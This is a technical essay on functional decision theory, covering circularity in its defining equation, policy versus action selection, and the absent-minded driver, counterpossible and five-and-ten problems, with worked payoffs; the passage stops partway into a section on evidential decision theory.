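An agent's *P* covers the outputs of mathematical functions, and one of those functions is FDT. In an aside on EDT, Yudkowsky and Soares say that their equation does not address how to construct a consistent *P* for an agent with beliefs about her own actions. They add that this may take a procedure that looks for a ratifiable choice, one that still looks best to an agent who is sure of making it. They don't repeat the aside for FDT, but they do test all three theories only on agents whose models accurately portray their situation. If that includes the agent's own behaviour, *P* must satisfy a condition they never write out. In their notation it would be

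$$P\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \underline{y}) = \mathrm{FDT}(P, G, y)\right) = 1 \quad \text{for every observation } y$$

The inner equality has the name on its left and the value on its right. Checking whether *P* is accurate requires running equation (4) with *P* as an input, so *P* is now the unknown, and it has to match the results of a function that depends on it. Reading the equation as a definition removes the circularity from computing an action, but requiring *P* to be accurate introduces circularity in the inputs.

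In Newcomb's problem this does no harm, because there is only one FDT variable and the do-operator overwrites it. The transparent version has two, one for seeing B full and one for seeing it empty. To decide what to do on seeing B full, Fiona sets the "full" variable and has to consult *P* about the "empty" one, since a mistaken prediction could lead to an empty box. Let *q* be the probability she gives to two-boxing if B is empty. Her two totals are

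$$\begin{aligned}
\text{one-box:}\quad & 0.99 \times 1{,}000{,}000 + 0.01 \times 1{,}000\,q = 990{,}000 + 10\,q\\
\text{two-box:}\quad & 0.01 \times 1{,}001{,}000 + 0.99 \times 1{,}000\,q = 10{,}010 + 990\,q
\end{aligned}$$

One-boxing wins for every *q* from 0 to 1. Yudkowsky and Soares say that the correct *q* is 1 and leave the reader to check this. The prediction is only about what she would do if she saw B full, so two-boxing when B is empty gains her $1,000 and loses her nothing, whatever she believes about the other case. Neither output depends on her belief about the other, and only one set of beliefs about the two outputs is accurate.

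Other payoffs remove this independence. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and then says "left" or "right". A perfect predictor pays her $10 if she gives the same answer she would have given on seeing the other side. Her graph has no arrow between the two FDT variables. The best output on heads is whichever answer she is certain she would give on tails, and vice versa. So a *P* that is certain of "left" in both cases is accurate, and so is a *P* that is certain of "right" in both. Equation (4) returns a definite action for either *P*, but requiring accuracy does not determine which one she should have.

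A defender of the definitional reading can answer that every decision theory takes the agent's beliefs as given and treats forming them as a separate task. That is a fair answer for beliefs about the weather or the predictor's record, where the agent can look for evidence. It is weaker here because the agent has to be right about what equation (4) will return, and that depends on which belief she uses in it. Still, equation (4) can define an action for every *P* even if nothing specifies which *P* to use.

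### Other ways of writing the theory

Three other formulations treat the function similarly. Levinstein and Soares first write the supposition as MyAlgorithm(*t*) = *a*, where *t* stands for all the algorithm's inputs. They replace MyAlgorithm with fdt(*P*, *G*) only because they are interested in agents who follow FDT. They describe the new expression as a variable indicating the agent's algorithm, so they name the function without using its value.

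Kocurek gives each option *a* an expected utility in a decision situation Δ, which bundles together the agent's probabilities, options and utilities:

$$\mathrm{FDT}(\Delta, a) = \sum_{s} P\left(s \,\|\, \operatorname*{argmax}_x \delta(\Delta, x) = a\right) V(a, s)$$

The double bar means "on the supposition that", and δ is the agent's algorithm, which assigns a value to each option. If δ is CDT, the agent can apply this formula without self-reference. Kocurek observes that FDT's advocates often seem to have in mind agents who know that their algorithm is FDT. Such an agent only supposes that FDT itself assigns *a* the highest value, and doesn't calculate any of the values.

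The formula in MacDermott and colleagues doesn't contain the function's name at all. In a mechanised causal graph, every ordinary variable has an extra parent that determines how it responds to its other inputs. For a decision *D* this parent, written *D̃*, is the agent's decision rule, which amounts to her policy when she makes only one decision. Their FDT agent chooses the rule *d̃* with the highest

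$$\mathbb{E}\left[U \mid \mathrm{do}(\tilde{D} = \tilde{d})\right]$$

For the rule "one-box if B is full, two-box if it is empty" in the transparent Newcomb problem, this comes to 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000, or $990,010. Fiona's total for one-boxing on seeing B full is the same when *q* is 1, but the calculation here does not use *q* because the intervention sets both responses at once.

| Form | What it evaluates | What the agent supposes | How the function appears on the right |
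| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | An action for one observation | FDT(<u>*P*</u>, <u>*G*</u>, <u>*x*</u>) = *a* | As a name |
| Levinstein and Soares | An action | fdt(*P*, *G*) = *a* | As a name |
| Kocurek | An option | δ ranks *a* highest | As a name, if δ is FDT |
| MacDermott and colleagues | A whole decision rule | *D̃* = *d̃* | Not at all |

The mechanised form is the closest of the four to an explicit definition. As a footnote in its paper acknowledges, it is a different rule from equation (4), which selects only the action for the current observation. It still needs a graph of logical dependence. In the coin game, it compares four rules, and "always left" and "always right" are both worth $10, so a tie replaces the multiple accurate beliefs.

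### Ties and missing maxima

Argmax gives the set of best actions, while the left side of equation (4) is a single action. The two match only if one action beats all the others. Newcomb's problem has a tie if the predictor is right 50.05% of the time, because one-boxing and two-boxing then both have an expected payoff of $500,500. A complete definition needs a rule for such cases, such as taking the option that comes first in the alphabet. The rule becomes part of the decision function, so a predictor who models the function also models the rule. In this problem, the choice of rule changes the agent's action but not her expected payoff.

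When there are several observations, the choice of tie-breaking rule can cost the agent money. Suppose the agent in the coin game assigns probability ½ to each answer on the side she doesn't see. "Left" and "right" are then both worth $5 to her. An alphabetical rule makes her say "left" on both sides, and she wins $10. A rule that favours "left" on heads and "right" on tails is also compatible with equation (4), but she wins nothing if she follows it.

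The equation also depends on the set of available actions, which is not trivial to specify. Soares and Fallenstein ask which actions a deterministic procedure "could have taken" when it will in fact take exactly one, but they set the question aside. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the set is finite, which guarantees a highest value. Without that assumption, the argmax can be empty. If an agent can name any positive whole number *n* and receives 1 − 1/*n* dollars, every number is worse than the next, so there is no best action.

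Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer the version that selects policies, but a finite set of actions does not guarantee that this version has a best policy. They allow infinitely many possible observations, so there can be infinitely many policies even with two actions. Suppose an agent will see some positive whole number and must answer "stop" or "go". A perfect predictor finds the lowest number at which she would say "stop" and pays her 1 − 1/*n* dollars if that number is *n*, or nothing if she would never stop. A policy that first says "stop" at 100 earns 99 cents and one that first says it at 1,000 earns 99.9 cents, but no policy earns the most, because a higher first number always pays more. Equation (4) still returns an answer for each number she might see, given a rule for ties, because it compares only two actions at a time. An agent who chooses whole policies could accept any that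 earns within a cent of a dollar, but infinitely many policies meet that standard.

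## The equation read as a condition on policies

To use equation (4) at one observation, an agent needs beliefs about what she would do at the others. A policy *f* specifies those actions. If *f* replaces those beliefs, the equation becomes the condition that, at each observation *x*, *f*(*x*) is a best action given what *f* does at all other observations.

Let *U*(*f*) be the expected utility of following *f*, and let *f*[*x* → *a*] be the policy that takes action *a* at *x* and otherwise agrees with *f*. The first line below is the condition, and the second is the explicit definition of an optimal policy:

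$$\begin{aligned}
f(x) &\in \operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\; U\big(f[x \to a]\big) \quad \text{for every observation } x\\
f^* &\in \operatorname*{argmax}_{f}\; U(f)
\end{aligned}$$

The sign ∈ ("is one of") allows ties. The unknown *f* appears on both sides of the condition, whereas the *f* on the right of the definition is only a placeholder that ranges over all the available policies. A policy that satisfies the condition is input-by-input optimal.

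The condition follows from equation (4) if the agent's beliefs about her own outputs are accurate and her graph has no arrow from her output at one observation to her output at another. Yudkowsky and Soares do not write the condition out.

*U*(*f*) is the value of a policy before the agent has observed anything. Updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009, evaluates choices from the same standpoint. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) illustrates this standpoint with counterfactual mugging, in which a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads it asks the agent for $10, and on tails it gives her $100 if she would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth ½ × (−10) + ½ × 100 = $45 and a policy of refusing is worth $0, so the condition requires her to pay even after she has seen heads, when paying can only lose her money.

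### Every optimal policy satisfies the condition

Suppose *f*\* is optimal. Then *U*(*f*\*[*x* → *a*]) ≤ *U*(*f*\*) for every *x* and *a*, because *f*\*[*x* → *a*] is itself a policy. Setting *a* = *f*\*(*x*) gives back *f*\*, so this choice of *a* maximizes *U*(*f*\*[*x* → *a*]) for every *x*.

In the transparent Newcomb problem the converse holds as well. The four policies have these values:

| If B is full | If B is empty | Expected payoff |
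| --- | --- | --- |
| One-box | Two-box | $990,010 |
| One-box | One-box | $990,000 |
| Two-box | Two-box | $11,000 |
| Two-box | One-box | $10,010 |

Only the best policy satisfies the condition, because the agent can improve each of the other three by changing one entry. She can do this because the best action at each observation doesn't depend on what she does at the other. When this independence holds and there are finitely many observations, every policy that is optimal input by input is also optimal overall.

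The condition also takes much less computation to check than the definition. With twenty observations and two actions available at each, applying the definition means comparing 1,048,576 policies, while checking the condition for a given policy means testing only twenty single changes.

The condition can have solutions even when no policy is optimal, as with the agent who earns 1 − 1/*n* dollars if *n* is the lowest number at which she would say "stop". Any policy that stops at exactly one number satisfies the condition. If she would stop only at 2, for example, she earns 50 cents. Changing that answer to "go" would leave her with nothing, and stopping at a higher number as well would make no difference. So infinitely many policies are optimal input by input, and the worst of them, stopping only at 1, earns nothing.

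### Two labels and three solutions

Bad solutions also exist in problems that do have an optimal policy. Suppose an agent chooses between *a* and *b*, forgets having chosen, and chooses again. A label tells her which round she is in. She gets $10 if she chooses *b* both times, $5 if she chooses *a* both times, and nothing if her choices differ. Demski and colleagues use this problem, with a green button for *b* and a red one for *a*.

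Let *q* be the probability that her policy chooses *b* in round 2. In round 1, *b* is then worth 10*q* and *a* is worth 5(1 − *q*). She should choose *b* if *q* is above 1/3 and *a* if it is below, and at exactly 1/3 the two are equally good. The same holds with the rounds exchanged. If her choice in one round is certain, the best reply in the other is to match it. If it is random, both actions must be equally good, which requires a probability of exactly 1/3 in the other round. That leaves three solutions:

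| Policy | Chance of *b* in each round | Expected payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always *a* | 0 | $5 |
| Always *b* | 1 | $10 |
| Randomise | 1/3 | 10 × 1/9 + 5 × 4/9 = $10/3 |

Only "always *b*" is optimal. "Always *a*" satisfies the condition because an agent would have to change both choices to do better, and the condition covers changes to only one at a time. The randomised solution also satisfies it, but is the worst of all policies that treat the two rounds alike. If the agent chooses *b* with the same probability *t* in both rounds, her expected payoff is 15*t*² − 10*t* + 5, which is lowest when *t* is 1/3.

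The difficulty disappears without the labels. Demski and colleagues note that an agent who sees the same thing in both rounds would choose green every time. Her single output determines both choices, so she compares $5 with $10. The bad solutions depend on her having two different observations, even though the labels give her no useful information.

### The absent-minded driver

The best-known problem with two choices and one observation comes from Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*. A driver on a highway wants to take the second exit, which is worth 4 to her. The first exit is worth 0, and driving past both is worth 1. The intersections look the same and she can't remember whether she has already passed one. If she drives on with probability *p* at every intersection, she takes the second exit with probability *p*(1 − *p*)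 and passes both with probability *p*², so

$$U(p) = 4p(1-p) + p^2 = 4p - 3p^2$$

Always driving on gives her 1, and tossing a coin gives her 1.25. Setting the slope of *U* to zero gives 4 − 6*p* = 0, so *p* = 2/3, with a payoff of 4/3. Since the curve bends downwards everywhere, this is the maximum, and no other value of *p* satisfies the condition. An FDT agent can reach it only if her actions include randomised ones. With a single observation, changing the policy at that observation changes the whole policy, so there are no choices at other observations to coordinate.

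Here too, the extra solutions return when the agents have labels. Itzhak Gilboa recast the problem as a game between two agents of the driver, either of whom is equally likely to face the first intersection. If they drive on with probabilities *p* and *q*, the expected payoff is 2*p* + 2*q* − 3*pq*. Driving on with probability 2/3 is still a solution, with an expected payoff of 4/3. But Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) point out in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* that the game also has equilibria in which one agent exits and the other drives on. Their expected payoff is 2, because the agent who drives on comes first half the time. The 4/3 solution is therefore the worst of the three for a driver with labels, but it is optimal for the original driver, who cannot follow the other two because she has no label to tell her which agent she is.

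### Checking the plan at an intersection

Piccione and Rubinstein studied what happens when the driver reconsiders her plan on the road. Suppose she can't randomise and has planned to drive on. At an intersection, she thinks it equally likely to be the first or the second, so exiting seems worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 she will get from her plan. She now wants to change her plan even though she has learned nothing, since she already knew she would reach an intersection. An FDT agent avoids this problem because when she supposes that her output is "exit", she supposes it at both intersections and expects 0.

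The conflict persists when the driver can randomise. If she drives on with probability *p* = 2/3, she reaches the first intersection on every trip and the second on two trips in three, so she assigns probability 3/5 to being at the first. If she assumes that any new rule will also apply at the next intersection, her best rule is now to drive on with probability 1/3. The self-consistency condition, that she would not want to change her rule on these terms, therefore excludes the optimal policy. Only driving on with probability 4/9 meets it, and that rule is worth 32/27, or about 1.19.

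They therefore considered a different test, in which the driver changes her action at the current intersection only and assumes that she will follow the original policy at the other. At *p* = 2/3, exiting is worth 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. Driving on is worth

$$\tfrac{3}{5}\left(\tfrac{1}{3}\times 4 + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1\right) + \tfrac{2}{5}\times 1 = 1.6$$

At *p* = 2/3, driving on and exiting are equally good, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. For any other *p*, the difference between them is proportional to 4 − 6*p*, the slope of *U*. Piccione and Rubinstein call a policy that passes this test "modified multiself consistent" and prove that every optimal policy passes it.

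They also show that a policy can satisfy the condition without being optimal. In their example, a decision maker chooses L or R, forgets which, and then chooses l or r. R followed by r is best, but L followed by l also satisfies the condition, because changing either choice alone doesn't help.

Piccione and Rubinstein's test is weaker than the condition from equation (4), because it changes the agent's choice on only one occasion. The condition changes her output at an observation, and so her choice on every occasion when she makes that observation. In the button problem without labels, "always *a*" passes the test, since switching to *b* in only one round earns nothing. It fails the condition from equation (4), since switching in both rounds earns more.

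Contributors to the symposium on Piccione and Rubinstein's article did not agree on which test is right. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, argue that the driver's considerations differ between planning and acting, but that there is no paradox. In their view, she can determine only her action at the intersection where she is, and can coordinate with herself only before she sets out. Piccione and Rubinstein reply that they see no compelling reason to treat this as the only way to understand the problem. The point about planning matters more for FDT than the dispute does. If an agent has to coordinate before she acts, she cannot find out whether she coordinated well by applying a test while acting.

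Jessica Taylor later proved a similar result for agents whose choices depend only on what they currently observe. According to the summary in *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a CDT agent can behave like a UDT agent if she forms beliefs about her situation by the self-indication assumption. Here that means weighting each situation by how often she expects to be in it, which is how the driver gets 3/5 and 2/5. Every policy that is optimal before any observation passes the CDT agent's test, but so does the suboptimal policy "always *a*" in the button problem with labels. The equals sign in "UDT = CDT + SIA", as people sometimes abbreviate the result, is therefore too strong.

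### When single changes are enough

Game theorists have a converse for agents who forget nothing. A policy is optimal if the agent, on reaching any observation, could not do better by changing only her action there. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the "no single improvement" property. It may suggest that only agents who forget can have bad solutions to the FDT condition.

The condition in equation (4) differs from the game theorists' property because the equation does not evaluate actions on the supposition that the agent has reached the observation. Suppose the agent remembers her first button press when she makes her second, and her policy is to choose *a* first and *a* again whatever she remembers. This policy earns $5. Changing only the first choice to *b* leads to *b* followed by *a*, which earns nothing. Changing only what she would do after *b* has no effect on *U*, because she never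 gets there. The policy therefore satisfies the condition. The game theorists' property rules it out, because an agent who had chosen *b* first would do better to choose *b* again, and an agent who knows this will choose *b* first.

In *Dynamic Consistency and Imperfect Recall*, Battigalli (1997) proposed a stronger test called constrained time consistency. When the agent reconsiders her current action, she may also revise what she would do at observations she could not reach under her original policy. In the version with memory, she can change her first choice and her reply to it together, so "always *a*" fails. Battigalli shows that every optimal policy passes his test. Some suboptimal policies also pass. "Always *a*" is one of them in the version with labels and no memory, because she reaches both labels under that policy and may revise her action at only one.

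When several agents interact, tests of this kind have the advantage that they can have solutions in games where whole-policy optimality has none. *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends Piccione and Rubinstein's test to games and proves that every finite game has a solution under it. One of the paper's games adds a policeman to the absent-minded driver's highway. He waits either at the first exit or further along the highway, and a camera catches the driver if she takes the second exit. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if she is caught. If each must choose a best whole policy against the other's, the game has no solution. The weaker test has solutions, but in one of them the driver always takes the first exit and the policeman waits there. Driving on once would only take her to the second exit and the camera. Driving on both times would let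 her escape, but the test only covers changes to one choice at a time.

### From choosing actions to choosing policies

Dai's first version of UDT, now called UDT 1.0, selects an action for the current observation. In a notation close to that of Demski and colleagues, it is

$$f(x) := \operatorname*{argmax}_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\big(u \mid f(x) = a\big)$$

Here *u* is the agent's utility, and the expectation uses the probabilities she had before observing anything. The equation has the same form as equation (4), but with conditioning in place of the do-operator. In the button problem, an agent who thinks her other instance will probably press red presses red as well.

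In 2010 Dai noticed that UDT 1.0 fails in problems where an agent has to coordinate with herself. In Dai's example, a predictor copies an agent and gives the copies the numbers 1 and 2. Each copy chooses A or B, and each gets $10 if their choices differ. If copy 1 imagines copy 2 making the same choice as her, whichever option she considers, she expects nothing either way. If she instead imagines copy 2 making the opposite choice, A and B both look worth $10, so she may as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons identically and also chooses A, so they get nothing.

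This failure differs from that of "always *a*" in the button problem. Two copies who both choose A do not satisfy the condition on policies, since either would gain by switching to B while the other still chose A. They go wrong because each assumes that the other's output would change with her own. In the button problem with labels, an agent can hold the other output fixed, predict it correctly, and still earn only half of what she could.

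Dai's remedy for both was to choose the whole policy at once:

$$f^* := \operatorname*{argmax}_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\big(u \mid f^* = f\big)$$

This version, UDT 1.1, changed the theory. Dai's original description did not include working out an optimal policy in advance, as the discussion of *UDT1.01* points out. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the procedure as an explicit calculation. Before receiving any input, the algorithm works out the expected utility of every mapping from inputs to outputs and picks the best one, *f*\*. When it receives input *X*, it returns *f*\*(*X*) without further calculation. In Dai's example, two of the four mappings earn $10. As long as both copies break the tie in the same way, copy 1 chooses A and copy 2 chooses B.

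*f*\* still appears on both sides of the equation for UDT 1.1. Demski and colleagues remark that the definitions of both versions of UDT are circular in a sense, and that quining resolves this. Like the decision rules of MacDermott and colleagues, UDT 1.1 has the advantage that the agent needs no beliefs about her outputs at other observations.

Demski and colleagues still want to keep the action-by-action version, because no powerful agent could feasibly work out its response to every observation in one computation. To prove that a UDT 1.0 agent would have no reason to modify itself, they assume what they call policy coordination, which they describe as "a bold and unjustifiable assumption". It requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, each of that policy's actions must also look at least as good to the agent on its own. "Always *a*" violates this in the button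 problem, since "always *b*" is better overall but pressing *b* alone looks worse. They say the assumption keeps an agent from getting stuck in a policy that is only locally optimal. That is true when changing a single action makes things strictly worse, but not when it makes no difference. Suppose the payoff is $10 if both choose *b* and nothing otherwise. An agent certain of "always *a*" is then stuck with nothing, even though the assumption holds, because changing any single action leaves the payoff the same.

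Yudkowsky and Soares do not print the policy version from their footnote, but putting policies in place of actions in equation (4) would give

$$f^* \in \operatorname*{argmax}_{f}\; \mathbb{E}\left(V \mid \mathrm{do}\left(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P}, \underline{G}, \cdot) = f\right)\right), \qquad \mathrm{FDT}(P, G, x) = f^*(x)$$

where the dot stands for every possible observation. They say that the choice of version matters only in "certain multi-agent dilemmas". The button problem has one agent with one set of preferences, so it falls under that description only if each occasion of choice counts as a separate agent.

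Other writers disagree about whether FDT has this repair, largely because some mean the printed equation and others the footnote. A wiki entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, states that FDT does not include the UDT 1.1 fix, which is true of equation (4). *FDT Does Not Endorse Itself in Asymmetric Games* considers games in which an agent and her exact copy receive different roles after the copying. It concludes that someone who knew in advance that she would enter such a game would convert to UDT, not FDT. A later note at the top of the post restricts this conclusion to the formulation in Yudkowsky and Soares's paper and allows that it may not apply to the version they prefer.

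### Does a different output here change the outputs elsewhere?

The condition on policies changes *f* at one observation and leaves it the same at the others. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, asks whether an FDT agent may do that. He supposes that FDT in fact outputs B for one problem and B′ for another. When an agent supposes that FDT outputs A for the first problem, may she still assume that it outputs B′ for the second?

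In the button problem, her answer decides what she does. These are the values she would calculate in round 1 under four different assumptions about round 2:

| What she supposes about round 2 | Value of *a* now | Value of *b* now | She chooses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It stays *a* | $5 | $0 | *a* |
| It stays *b* | $0 | $10 | *b* |
| It matches round 1 | $5 | $10 | *b* |
| It is the opposite of round 1 | $0 | $0 | Either |

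The two middle rows lead to the optimal policy for different reasons. If round 2 stays *b*, she must already have a correct belief about a good policy. If round 2 matches round 1, an arrow in her graph coordinates the two rounds. The condition on policies then no longer describes her reasoning, because she never considers changing one output alone.

Schwarz worries that if an agent isn't allowed to hold FDT's other outputs fixed, FDT would sometimes recommend an action because of the advantages of a different action in a different problem. Suppose she can take $1 or $2 on Monday, and $100 or nothing on Tuesday. If supposing that FDT takes the $1 also meant supposing that it takes the $100, while supposing that it takes the $2 meant supposing that it takes nothing on Tuesday, she would give up a dollar on Monday for the sake of $100 she could take on Tuesday anyway.

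Yudkowsky and Soares let the graph determine whether one output affects the other. They hold the other output fixed in the transparent Newcomb problem, but equation (4) does not require this in general. An arrow between the two outputs would be as legitimate as any other if there were a reason to draw it.

Choosing whole policies avoids the question for observations within one problem, because the supposition then covers the output for every observation. The question remains for problems that differ in *P* or *G*, because a policy in the repaired equation covers every *x* but only one pair of *P* and *G*. Another FDT agent with slightly different probabilities computes the same function on a different input. Working out what that agent would do if this policy were different still requires an arrow in the graph or a reason for leaving it out.

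## Why the value of an unchosen output is a problem for both readings

Whenever an agent compares two outputs of her decision function, at least one is an output the function does not return. Under both readings of equation (4), the comparison requires knowing how well things would have gone if the function had returned that output.

### A supposition that could not be true

Supposing that a fixed function returned a different output means supposing something logically impossible (a counterpossible). Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT's main drawback relative to CDT is the lack of a satisfactory account of such suppositions.

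To avoid this problem, the agent could ask what would happen if she made her decisions with a different function, since that could have been true. She would go through a list of such functions and imitate the one that does best. Yudkowsky and Soares call this variant FDT′ and find that it brings the problem back. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor models the function that the agent actually runs. If she imagines only herself running another function, the prediction stays the same and two-boxing looks better. To keep the prediction in line with her action, she has to imagine that everyone who predicts her actual function predicts the other function's output. She is then again supposing that her function behaves in a way it doesn't.

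Schwarz suggests a milder supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in this problem", and asks why Yudkowsky and Soares do not use it. It is an ordinary claim that might have been true, and it can concern what an agent was like before the prediction. If she had been a different kind of agent then, a predictor who studied her would have studied a different kind of agent. But the supposition does not extend to a twin on the other side of the universe who independently came to reason as she does, because that twin would be the same even if she had been different. FDT is meant to handle such a twin, since both compute the same function, so it needs a supposition about the function itself.

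### Vacuous truth

On the standard account, which goes back to Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, "if A were so, C would be so" is true if C holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which A holds. If A holds in no possible world, there are no worlds to check, and the conditional is "vacuously true" whatever C is. So "if 2 + 2 were 5, pigs would fly" and "if 2 + 2 were 5, pigs would not fly" are both true.

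Proofs by contradiction support the standard account. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician supposes that there is one, multiplies all the primes together, adds 1, and derives a prime larger than the largest. She accepts every step, including the final contradiction, as what would be true under the supposition. Schwarz argues that if FDT's suppositions work this way, "FDT is doomed", because everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. For example, if FDT recommended two-boxing, box B would be empty and would also contain a million dollars.

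The effect on expected utility is easy to calculate. Suppose an agent knows that her function returns "one-box". Every conditional about two-boxing is then true, so each of the four possible payoffs gets probability 1, and two-boxing is worth

$$0 + 1{,}000 + 1{,}000{,}000 + 1{,}001{,}000 = 2{,}002{,}000$$

dollars, against $990,000 for one-boxing. If her function returns "two-box", one-boxing is worth the same $2,002,000, against $11,000. Neither output is best by its own lights, so neither satisfies the equation.

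Subtracting $2,000,000 from every payoff should make no difference to what she chooses. But the unchosen action is then worth −$5,998,000, while the actual one is worth −$1,010,000 if she one-boxes or −$1,989,000 if she two-boxes, so both outputs now satisfy the equation. If all counterpossibles are true, the result depends on where the utility scale has its zero, which is arbitrary.

Many philosophers reject the standard account because people treat some counterpossibles as false. Daniel Nolan gives the example that if Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared. Squaring the circle with ruler and compass is impossible, yet this conditional seems true, and the conditional that they would have cared seems false. Defenders of the standard account, such as Timothy Williamson, answer that both are true and that people are applying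 a rule of thumb that works for ordinary conditionals but fails here.

Yudkowsky and Soares give an example from mathematics, saying we should expect elliptic curves (curves defined by a certain kind of cubic equation) to have different properties if Fermat's last theorem were false. The theorem's history partly supports both sides. In the 1980s, mathematicians showed that a counterexample to the theorem would produce an elliptic curve without a property called modularity. That conditional was informative while the theorem was unproven. Andrew Wiles then proved that every curve of the relevant kind is modular, and the conditional became a step in a proof by contradiction.

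Even if the critics of vacuous truth are right, they have shown only that some counterpossibles are false. An FDT agent needs to know which ones. In Newcomb's problem, she needs the specific claim that box B would be empty with probability 0.99 if her function returned "two-box".

### What each reading needs

Yudkowsky and Soares do not spell out what this means for the two readings of their equation, but it follows from four premises:

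1. On given inputs, the function returns exactly one output.
2. Equation (4) picks that output because its expected value is highest, so if there are two or more actions, it compares the output with at least one that the function does not return.
3. The value of an output that the function does not return is the value of what would happen if it did, which is a counterpossible.
4. What actually happens fixes only the value of the output that the function does return.

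On the definitional reading, the agent needs a value for every output before she can pick one. If the facts supply only one value, she cannot evaluate the right side of the equation. Whoever fills in the missing values by hand also decides which action she picks.

The fixed-point reading seems to need less, because it starts with an output and only tests it. But the test is whether the output is best, and being best means being at least as good as the others, so it needs the same values. In Newcomb's problem, let *y* be the value of two-boxing if the function in fact returns "one-box", and *z* the value of one-boxing if it in fact returns "two-box":

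| The function returns | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing | The output passes if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One-box | $990,000 | *y* | *y* is at most $990,000 |
| Two-box | *z* | $11,000 | *z* is at most $11,000 |

Fiona's graph sets *y* to $11,000 and *z* to $990,000, so only one-boxing passes. If nothing restricts *z*, a defender of two-boxing can set it to 0, and two-boxing passes too. If the values of unchosen outputs are arbitrary, the condition excludes nothing in any problem, because we can give every other output the same value as the actual one, which then ties for best.

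As the button problem showed, a bad policy can satisfy the condition even when every policy has a definite payoff. Here any policy can satisfy it, because the other policies' payoffs are missing.

A natural restriction requires an output to have the same value whether or not the function returns it. Then *y* must be $11,000 and *z* must be $990,000, as in Fiona's graph. But a fixed function returns only one of the two outputs, so one row of the table describes something impossible. Taking the missing value from that row presupposes an answer to the question the restriction was supposed to settle.

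### The five-and-ten problem

An agent may assign a bad value to an unchosen action even if it reasons without error. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about, illustrates this with a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent is a program that can refer to its own code, and its universe is another program that pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent searches for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take 5, I get *x*, and if I take 10, I get *y*", where *x* and *y* can be 0, 5 or 10. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, and otherwise takes the $10.

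Since the 10 is worth more, one would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the 10. But consider the sentence

$$S:\quad (A = 5 \rightarrow U = 5)\;\wedge\;(A = 10 \rightarrow U = 0)$$

where *A* is what the agent takes and *U* is what it gets. The argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose *S* is provable.
2. Given enough time, the agent finds a proof of *S*, or of another sentence that favours the 5, and takes the 5.
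3. It then gets 5, so the first half of *S* is true.
4. It does not take the 10, so the second half is true as well, because in logic "if *p*, then *q*" is true whenever *p* is false.
5. So if *S* is provable, *S* is true. The agent can prove this from its own code.
6. By Löb's theorem, a proof that *S* is true if provable guarantees a proof of *S*.
7. The agent therefore finds such a proof and takes the 5.

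*Embedded Agency* calls this a "spurious proof". The proof contains no mistake, and thinking for longer does not help the agent. The second half of *S* is true only because the agent does not take the $10 bill, which also makes "if I take 10, I get 10" true.

This is a problem for both readings because each allows the agent to take the 5, the worse of the two actions. The agent starts without knowing its procedure's result and ends with a definite action, as the definitional reading requires. Taking the 5 also passes as a fixed point, as the constraint reading requires, because the agent has proved that the 5 is worth 5 and that the 10 is worth 0.

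Changing how the agent searches for proofs helps only in easy cases. Suppose it looks for any proofs about what its actions lead to, shortest first, and then takes the better action. In the simple universe it takes the 10, since it is easy to prove that 5 leads to 5 and 10 leads to 10. But spurious proofs can also be short, and they do not get much longer when the universe is harder to predict. If an equivalent but harder-to-predict program replaces the universe, the shortest proof is spurious again. Uncertainty about the situation does not remove the problem either, because an agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can reason in the same way within that 95%.

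The same rule of logic can also make an unchosen action look too good. Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that evaluates policies by proof. For each outcome, from best to worst, it checks the policies in turn and returns the first one that arithmetic proves would lead to that outcome. One example is a program that always outputs "Low", where "High", "Med" and "Low" are supposed to earn 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that the program does not output "Med", so it also proves that if the program outputs "Med", the outcome is 3. If the procedure checks "Med" before "High", it reports "Med" as the best policy.

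Soares and Fallenstein credit Tsvi Benson-Tilsen with showing that this does not happen when the procedure evaluates itself. Suppose one could prove in arithmetic that the procedure does not return some policy. Then one could also prove that this policy leads to the best outcome. Unless the procedure had already found another policy that leads to the best outcome, it would find that proof on its first pass and return this policy, which would make the original proof's conclusion false. Either way, the procedure ends up with the best policy for which it can prove an outcome.

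This result supports the definitional reading, but its scope is limited. The procedure requires determining whether each sentence it checks has a proof, which no computer can do in general. It also handles only outcomes that the agent can prove. Soares and Fallenstein point out that a version for uncertain outcomes would need probabilities conditional on the algorithm returning something it does not return.

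Equation (4) gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem because its graph has an arrow from the function's output to the money. The graph gives a value for taking the 10 regardless of what the agent can prove about itself. But someone still has to construct the graph, and an agent that constructed it from proofs about itself could end up with the spurious value for taking the 10.

### Agents who are certain of what they will do

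For an EDT agent, the value of an unchosen action can go missing because of how conditional probability works. The probability that box B is full given that she two-boxes is

$$P(\text{full} \mid \text{two-box}) = \frac{P(\text{full and two-box})}{P(\text{two-box})}$$

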